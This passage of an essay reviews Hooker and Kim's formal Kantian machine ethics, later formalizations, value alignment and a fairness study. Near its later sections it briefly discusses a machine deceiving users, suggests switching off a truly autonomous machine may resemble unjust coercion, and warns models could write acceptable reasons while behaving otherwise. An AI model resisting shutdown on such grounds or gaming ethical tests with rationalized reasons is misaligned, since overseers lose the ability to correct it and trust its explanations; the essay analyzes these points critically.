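The reasons in an action plan also determine what counts as a violation of autonomy. Suppose a pedestrian wants to catch a bus on the other side of the street and plans to cross as soon as no cars are coming. If the road is clear and a stranger pulls her back, he violates her autonomy. If a car is coming and she cannot hear his warning, he can pull her back without violating it, because she never planned to cross in front of a car.

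In general, an action plan interferes with someone else's if the reasons for both can apply at the same time and carrying out one prevents the other. "No car is coming" and "a car is coming" cannot both be true, so the rescue does not interfere with the pedestrian's plan. Stopping a bicycle thief does not violate his autonomy, because the theft has no coherent rationale, but using force to stop him may be wrong for other reasons.

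Whether pulling the pedestrian back is interference depends largely on what she intended. If she had seen the car and decided to run across anyway, it would be, unless her plan was unethical on other grounds.

Hooker and Kim's utilitarian principle applies only to action plans that pass the generalization and autonomy tests. A plan satisfies the principle only if the agent can rationally believe that it produces at least as much expected utility as any other available act that passes both tests. Utility is whatever the agent values as an end in itself, such as happiness. This restriction solves the problem of the manager and the shareholders. Sending her to prison fails the autonomy test, so it is ruled out however many people would benefit.

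### The patient again

Hooker and Kim looked in Buchanan and Brock's book for a reason why notifying the supervisor would violate the patient's autonomy, but found only the two ethicists' opinion. Under Hooker and Kim's definition, notifying the supervisor does not in itself violate autonomy. The patient may prefer that the supervisor not know, but a preference is not an action plan. If the patient also plans not to tell the supervisor personally, the machine does not interfere with that plan.

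Hooker and Kim assume that notifying passes the generalization test and produces more utility, since the drug makes the patient more comfortable. It seems to follow that the machine should notify, though they do not say so. That is hard to accept when a competent adult has turned down a minor comfort. It also suggests that their definition of autonomy omits privacy, because a machine could reveal a patient's secrets without violating autonomy as long as this did not stop the patient from doing anything. They could count the patient's distress as a loss of utility, but then privacy would depend on how much the patient minded losing it.

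The Andersons continued to treat notification as a serious matter. In slides hosted by Internet2 (2017) on a later eldercare robot, notifying scores −2 on respect for autonomy and warning scores −1. In October 2018, after Hooker and Kim's criticism, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) still derived the principles for such a robot from cases where ethicists agree.

Hooker and Kim also considered a harder version of the case, in which the supervisor will withdraw privileges that the patient plans to use. Notifying can now interfere with an action plan, so they made consent one of the reasons in the machine's rule: if the patient has given informed consent to notification and has not taken the medication on time, notify. A patient who knows the rule can rationally plan to use the privileges after taking the medication, or after skipping it without having consented. Neither plan can apply when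 the machine's rule does. Notifying without consent would interfere with the second plan.

For the consent to count, staff must make sure the patient understands the terms, perhaps by discussing them instead of handing over forms. The patient must also have a realistic alternative to agreeing. The rule would still need to provide for patients who change their minds. If consent on admission were permanent, the machine could keep notifying over a patient's protests and, by this definition, never violate the patient's autonomy.

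### Whose description of the act?

All of these results depend on stating the action plan correctly, and a narrow enough plan will pass the generalization test whatever it permits. Suppose an ambulance driver is stuck in traffic with no emergency to attend, but uses the siren and lights anyway. His reasons are that he is late for an appointment with his boss, the traffic will hold him up unless he uses the siren, and he can get away with it. Ambulance drivers are rarely in this situation, so the city would probably not react even if they all did the same, and the plan passes the test.

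Hooker and Kim reply that these are probably not his real reasons. Suppose he were late to pick up his children from day care because the engine would not start. If he would use the siren then too, the boss and the traffic are incidental. He uses it because being on time is important and he will otherwise be late. If every ambulance driver with those reasons did the same, the city would start to monitor its drivers, and he could no longer get away with it.

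Hooker and Kim therefore require an action plan to be maximal, meaning as general as the agent's real reasons allow. If the driver's plan is to use the siren whenever being on time is important, he cannot test a narrower version instead.

This works for a driver who is honest about what else he would do. But a driver who really would use the siren only for his boss already has a maximal plan, and it passes. It seems odd that he may do something that a colleague with a more general plan may not. If he is asked why the boss is a special case and answers that the boss can fire him, his plan becomes more general, because a driver can lose his job in other ways. But the logic does not determine when such questions, which have to end at some point, should end.

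The real reasons behind a machine's rule are even harder to find. Team members may have approved the rule for different reasons, while the code records only the conditions. A company could also write a hundred narrow rules that might each pass the test alone but together let its ambulances use the siren whenever they are late. The maximality requirement would exclude these rules if we knew they all came from one general plan, but it gives us no way to find that out.

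Hooker and Kim leave humans to identify maximal action plans, and say that their method requires human judgment only on matters of fact. What the driver would do on the way to day care is a matter of fact, but facts alone may not settle whether two situations are so alike that he needs a reason to treat them differently. Transparency also depends on this judgment. Hooker and Kim say that a machine can explain what it did by citing the maximal action plan behind its rule, but that explanation can be no better than the programmers' account of their own reasons.

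### Automating the test

Hooker and Kim did not build a system, but as a next step they proposed an "ethical blocks world", a simplified setting in which every agent has precisely defined action plans and a computer can do the assessment. Thomas Powers had discussed in 2006 which logics might suit a Kantian machine, but Dyoub and colleagues note that he did not propose an implementation.

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, implemented a Kantian test by adding about 100 lines of code to an existing logic of obligation in Isabelle, a program that helps construct and check proofs. Each rule consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. The test prohibits a rule if the act would no longer achieve the goal once everyone followed the rule, which is close to Hooker's generalization principle. Given a few assumptions about trust, Singh used Isabelle to prove that lying is prohibited but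 joking is permissible, since a joke can amuse people who do not believe it.

Singh's version passed all eight tests that Singh devised from moral intuition and the philosophical literature, while an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two. Singh checked the code against the tests while writing it, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

Isabelle also proved that one may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is. Hooker permits such a lie if its purpose is to keep a hiding place secret. Singh follows Korsgaard, who describes it as lying to a liar, because the murderer conceals his intentions. The two descriptions permit different lies. Korsgaard accepts that hers does not cover a murderer who announces his intentions, so it may not cover lying to the police looking for the Frank family, who presumably did not pretend to be anyone else.

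Singh acknowledges that people can tailor a rule to pass the test. For example, a rule that permits lying for easy money if one's name is John Doe will pass. Hooker and Kim could reject it because the liar's name plays no part in his reasoning, but Isabelle is given only the rule, so it can't check the liar's reasoning.

A badly chosen circumstance can also make the test forbid something innocent. If a man marries another man and the circumstance in his rule is only that he is a man, the test seems to forbid the marriage, because sexual reproduction would stop if every man did the same. If the circumstance is that he loves the man, the rule passes. Kantians often prefer the second version because people generally marry for love, but whoever writes the rule has to know this. Singh considers how to translate real situations into rules an open problem.

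*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson 2026) leaves circumstances out of its rules to prevent tailoring, so a rule has only an act and a purpose. Olson's logic has a symbol for causation, which Hooker and Kim's formula lacks, so it can directly express that an act would no longer achieve its purpose. In one example, Karli wants money to travel and gets it by falsely promising to repay Jan. A mechanical step replaces the names with variables and produces the rule that everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to someone. Nobody would then believe such promises, so Karli's promise would not get her the money.

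The proof assumes that people believe these promises only if nobody ever breaks one, which is much too strict. Olson recognizes that promising survives occasional lapses and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic.

The mechanical step would remove John Doe's name but leave other details in place, so the ambulance driver could still say that his purpose was to be on time for his boss. Without circumstances, the logic also cannot distinguish a driver late for a meeting from one rushing to a heart attack, unless the purpose mentions the patient.

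In Olson's second example, Karli murders a rival candidate to get a job and hold it securely. If everyone with this purpose did the same, someone would murder Karli and she would not hold the job securely, so the logic prohibits the murder. But the argument depends on including "securely" in the purpose and, like Hooker's generalization principle, would not rule out a killing done purely out of hatred.

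Olson grants that a poor description of the act can also defeat the test. When Karli murders her rival, she destroys a collection of cells, and the murder might pass the test under that description. Hooker and Kim's maximality requirement does not help, because it makes the reasons more general but does not change the description of the act. Olson thinks choosing the right description probably still takes moral intuition and judgment, so Hooker and Kim may not be able to do without intuition.

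## Autonomous machines, learned values and fairness

In 2018 Hooker and Kim treated the programmer as the agent and tested the rules the programmer gave a machine. A year later, in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, they turned to machines that would make their own rules.

People often fear autonomous machines because they think such machines do whatever they like. A widely cited definition from 1996 describes an autonomous agent as a system that acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". Hooker and Kim agree that such a system would be dangerous, since a robot caregiver that chose its own means might cook the owner's cat for dinner. But they call this independence, not autonomy. A child who defends the answer 2 + 2 = 5 as his autonomous choice misunderstands autonomy. In their view, so does someone who defends harming the innocent in the same way.

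### Must an autonomous machine be ethical?

Hooker and Kim's argument has three premises:

1. Behavior is autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.

It follows that unethical behavior is never autonomous action.

The first premise extends Hooker's distinction between action and mere behavior to machines. Circuits or a neural network cause what a machine does, but it counts as action if the machine's reasons can also explain it. Hooker and Kim can therefore call a machine autonomous even though its behavior has causes, as human behavior does.

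The second premise is doubtful because muddled reasons often do explain what someone did, as the gambler at the slot machine illustrates. The third premise comes from the universality of reason, which does not depend on being human. If that premise is sound, the same principles bind any agent, and a machine does not need feelings or sympathy to follow them.

Even if all three premises are true, they offer less protection than the title suggests. A machine that deceives its users because deception is convenient is not acting autonomously by Hooker and Kim's definition, but the deception does just as much harm.

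Hooker and Kim recognize that a machine can be independent without being autonomous in their sense. California law, for example, defines an autonomous vehicle only by its ability to drive without a human's active control or monitoring. Hooker and Kim want policymakers to ensure that independent machines also have "the capacity for true autonomy". But people have that capacity and still often lie to each other. A machine that has it could likewise sometimes fail to test its reasons, or act on reasons that fail the test.

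The autonomy principle protects every agent, so it would also limit how humans may control a truly autonomous machine. Hooker and Kim permit coercion that prevents only unethical behavior. A robot may grab a thief's arm, but it may not lock someone in a closet to stop him from cheating on his taxes, because that would also prevent him from doing many ethical things. Switching off a machine seems more like locking someone in a closet, since it would prevent the machine's ethical actions too.

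Hooker and Kim anticipated the complaint that they had offered no engineering solution, and replied that the first step is a better concept of autonomy. This is reasonable, since engineers who aim for independence will build something different from engineers who aim for coherent reasons. Under Hooker and Kim's concept, an autonomous ambulance would have to give a reason for each action and work out what would happen if every ambulance acted on that reason. They thought building such a machine would be extremely hard and perhaps feasible only in limited areas, such as driving or household chores. They said they were not claiming that anyone can or should build one. Until someone does, they would apply the principles to the designer, as they did in 2018.

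### Why copying people is not enough

Kim and Hooker also wrote three papers on value alignment with Thomas Donaldson of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Value alignment means making an AI system act in line with human values or with sound ethical principles. These goals differ because we can learn what people value by watching them, but not whether their values are right.

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Kim, Donaldson and Hooker called systems "mimetic" if they imitate people and "anchored" if they start from values or principles with their own justification. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was mimetic. It learned to converse from Twitter users, and when some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in kind. Microsoft shut it down immediately.

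The objection is partly that people set a bad example, but it is also logical. No set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what anyone ought to do, so "few people tell the truth" cannot show that lying is ethical. Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values would fill the gap, but Kim and colleagues reply that people do not even want to have all the values they observe in each other.

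A designer could choose better examples for a machine to learn from, but would need a standard of good behavior to choose them. Johnson and Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians it copied did, and on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) made a similar point in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* about the Moral Machine, a website that has collected more than 30 million answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. One group of researchers used the answers to estimate how much people value saving, for example, a young person over an old one. People in some cultures might also value members of an ethnic minority less, but the website's designers made an ethical choice to leave race out of the dilemmas. Kim and colleagues consider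 the resulting values neither an accurate picture of the culture nor ethically sound, because the other preferences remain unexamined.

These arguments work well against pure imitation, but less well against someone who weighs people's considered judgments against principles and revises both, as Kim himself later proposed with the Andersons.

### Test propositions

The third paper, *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021), used observation differently. An ethical principle and an action plan together yield a test proposition, a statement that must be true if the plan is to be ethical. Observation then determines whether the proposition is true.

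Suppose an ambulance follows the rule of using its siren and lights whenever they would save time. The generalization principle yields the test proposition that the designer can rationally believe the siren and lights would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip. If evidence shows that most drivers would start to ignore them, the proposition is false and the rule is unethical. The ethical judgment comes from the principle, since the evidence concerns only how drivers behave.

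People's values can be part of the evidence. In some places, drivers push into a main road without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect it and make room. Elsewhere this would cause accidents. A self-driving car should learn the local custom because the custom affects what will happen when the car pulls out, but it does not have to assume that the custom is right.

The siren case is harder than the traffic case because machine learning finds patterns in past events, and nobody has seen the city that the test proposition describes, where every ambulance uses its siren on every trip. For the watch thief, Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react if theft became widespread. But shop owners may not know, and according to the 2018 paper, a poll gives only a first approximation to what it is rational to believe. A poll also cannot settle how strong the evidence must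 be before a belief becomes irrational, because that is a question about good reasoning.

### Braking for a pedestrian

In the most revealing example, a driver is moving fast, with another car close behind, when a pedestrian dashes in front of her. If she brakes hard, she will miss the pedestrian but may cause a rear collision. If she does not brake, she is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian.

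The pedestrian and the driver behind both have plans that an injury would prevent. In this case, the driver's act respects another person's plan only if

◇P(A₁ ∧ A₂)

Here A₁ is what the driver does and A₂ is what the other person plans to do. She must be able to rationally believe that both are physically possible together. (A plan can also pass if the reasons for it and for the other person's plan cannot both apply, but here they can.)

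Braking passes because a rear collision might not happen, "even if this is improbable", while not braking fails. Since braking is the only option left, the driver must brake and need not compare the expected harm. The 2019 paper adds that this is not a trolley problem, where someone suffers whatever one does, and that there is little point in asking drivers for their opinions because physics determines the answer.

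Braking is probably the right answer, but the test would give the same answer in cases where braking is wrong. Suppose the vehicle behind is a minibus full of children. If the driver brakes, there is a 95% chance of a fatal crash. If she does not, the pedestrian is certain to suffer a broken leg, but nothing worse. Braking still passes the test because there is a 5% chance that nobody on the minibus gets hurt, and not braking still fails. The utilitarian principle cannot correct the result, because it compares only options that have passed the other tests.

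If the pedestrian has a 1% chance of jumping clear, not braking also passes, and the driver has to compare the expected harm of the two choices. A tiny change in the pedestrian's risk can therefore reverse the decision, while raising the children's risk from 5% to 95% makes no difference unless not braking also passes.

The formula is also weaker than the principle as Hooker states it in words. The principle forbids a plan that the agent is rationally bound to believe interferes with other people's ethical plans. The formula requires only that the agent can believe that it might not. Ford's managers had to believe that the Pinto's gas tank would injure someone, but it was physically possible that it never would, so their plan violated the principle as worded but satisfied the formula.

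A broader version, which Hooker and Kim call joint autonomy, covers actions that are bound to interfere with someone in a group even if nobody can tell whom, such as throwing a bomb into a crowd. It does not deal with uncertainty about whether anyone will be hurt. To handle that risk, the test would have to replace "possible" with "likely enough", and someone would have to choose the threshold, because consistency alone does not determine it.

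### Rules or trained judgment

Because the tests apply to action plans, Kim and colleagues require the part of an AI system that makes ethical decisions to consist of rules, though other parts can learn from data. For example, a neural network might recognize a pedestrian while a rule determines when to brake. They cite a 2018 news report that many self-driving car companies were returning to rules, and argue that programmers have much experience with very large rule-based systems.

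In the first paper they wrote with Donaldson, Kim and Hooker had also allowed a network's output to be a condition in a rule, such as "if the network recommends the siren, use the siren". But Hooker and Kim regard a network's output as a cause of behavior, not a reason for it. With such a rule, the designer would have to find out what would happen if every ambulance followed the network's recommendations, which is difficult when nobody understands how the network produces them.

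Hooker continued to rely on rules in "Declarative Ethics for AI Systems", a September 2024 position paper published in the workshop proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, 2024). "Declarative" means that the programmer states what a solution must satisfy, not the steps for finding it. Hooker proposed a separate system that would test the rules offline, using machine learning to judge whether the test propositions are true. He also answered the common question of how logical rules can handle exceptions. Each rule includes its reasons, so using a siren in an emergency and using it to save time are different action plans, and one can pass while the other fails.

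The leading AI companies instead train neural networks to follow principles written in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between giving Claude models clear rules and cultivating good values and judgment in them. It keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases but mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

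Like Hooker, both companies start from stated principles instead of treating average human behavior as the standard, and both think that reasons matter. However, neither derives its principles from consistency or gives a formal test that each action must pass. Both also try to cultivate a kind of ethical judgment that Hooker and Kim hoped to do without.

On the other hand, a general-purpose model receives requests that nobody could list in advance, so writing a rule for each would be very hard. Hooker and his co-authors worked through individual rules by hand. Their method produces a clearer result than trained judgment for a written rule, but trained judgment can at least be applied to cases that no rule covers.

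The two approaches also differ on human control. Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight for now, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Hooker and Kim's truly autonomous machine would have no flawed values to correct, but people would need a way to distinguish it from a machine that only appeared to have coherent reasons.

That is difficult even when a machine states its reasons. Hooker and Kim said in 2019 that an autonomous system based on neural networks would have to produce reasons along with its choices. Language models can now write out their reasoning, but this account may leave out what determined the choice.

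If Hooker's tests examined only the written reasons, a model could pass them while behaving in ways those reasons don't explain. Training a model to pass the tests might make this worse, since it could learn to write acceptable reasons without changing what it does. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker noted in 2018 that people do the same when they rationalize. So someone also has to check whether the stated reasons explain the behavior, which is Hooker and Kim's first premise.

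### Fairness between groups

The other half of Hooker's position paper is about AI systems that decide who gets a loan, a job interview or parole. Here he used optimization instead of modal logic, proposing that such systems be trained to maximize a social welfare function that balances accuracy with fairness, rather than to minimize error, the usual goal. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, had already proposed this general approach, using mortgage lending as an example.

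The usual way to assess fairness is to compare statistics for different groups. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, examined three such measures:

- Demographic parity: the system selects the same share of each group.
- Equalized odds: it selects the same share of the qualified people in each group.
- Predictive rate parity: among the people it selects, the same share of each group is qualified.

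These measures can conflict. In a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a program for parole decisions, critics called it unfair because it did not equalize the odds, while defenders called it fair because it achieved predictive rate parity. None of the measures accounts for how much selection matters to the people affected. Davis points out in *Tepper School Study Offers a Better Way to Make AI Fairer* that being denied a mortgage may hurt a disadvantaged applicant much more than an advantaged one.

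Chen and colleagues therefore judged the measures by a formula called alpha fairness. If uᵢ is the utility, or well-being, of person i, and Σ means adding over everyone, the score is

Σ uᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α), if α is not 1

Σ log uᵢ, if α = 1

When α is 0, the score is total utility. Larger values of α give more weight to people who are badly off. Setting α to 1 gives proportional fairness, which measures each person's gain as a proportion of their current utility. As α grows without limit, the formula approaches Rawls's rule of helping the worst-off.

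Two applicants might compete for one loan that would raise the first applicant's utility from 1 to 2 and the second's from 2 to 3.5. With α at 0, the second applicant gets the loan, because a gain of 1.5 is larger than a gain of 1. With α at 1, the first gets it, because doubling someone's utility adds about 0.69 to the score and a 75% increase adds about 0.56. Chen and colleagues proved that, for any number of applicants, choosing the people who would each add the most to the score maximizes it.

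They then applied this to a disadvantaged group in three invented scenarios. In the first, members of the group gain somewhat less from selection, for example because they are less likely to be hired after a job interview. If the employer interviews 60% of all applicants, the best policy selects equal shares of both groups when α is 0.833. At α = 1, a common benchmark in engineering, it selects a larger share of the disadvantaged group, so equal selection rates may be less fair than they look.

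In the second scenario, some disadvantaged applicants to a university would benefit more than anyone else. Equal rates require an even smaller α, because maximizing total utility already favors those applicants.

The third scenario is about mortgages that could end in eviction. A third of the disadvantaged group would be worse off with a loan, and alpha fairness never selects people whom selection would harm. If the lender approves 80% of all applicants, no value of α produces equal rates.

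The other two measures, equalized odds and predictive rate parity, did less well. If the number of people selected equals the number qualified, both require selecting exactly the qualified people, so they measure only accuracy. When places are scarce, equalized odds is more useful, though it generally requires less fairness than demographic parity. Predictive rate parity is informative only if the system selects more people than are qualified, which Chen and colleagues think is rare, except possibly in parole.

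These results follow from the formula and invented numbers, not data on real applicants. Chen and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same starting utility and assumed that qualified people benefit more from selection than unqualified people in the same group. A bank may know how often borrowers default, but it is unlikely to know how much an eviction would harm each family. Someone also has to choose α, as with the threshold in the Hooker–Williams formula. Chen and colleagues cite arguments for alpha fairness dating back to John Nash in 1950, but their aim is to explore its implications, not defend it.

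Alpha fairness might still have a place in Hooker's ethics. In a footnote to *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson allow that a mixture of utility and equity could replace total utility in the utilitarian principle. A lender would then maximize this mixture only among policies that pass the generalization and autonomy tests. The position paper does not make this connection and treats ethical rules and group fairness as separate problems.

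Hooker also claims more for the fairness study than it supports. He says it shows that a suitable α can produce the desired degree of parity across multiple groups at once. But the study models one protected group and the rest of the population, and does not establish how far fairness in the whole population would produce parity across all groups.
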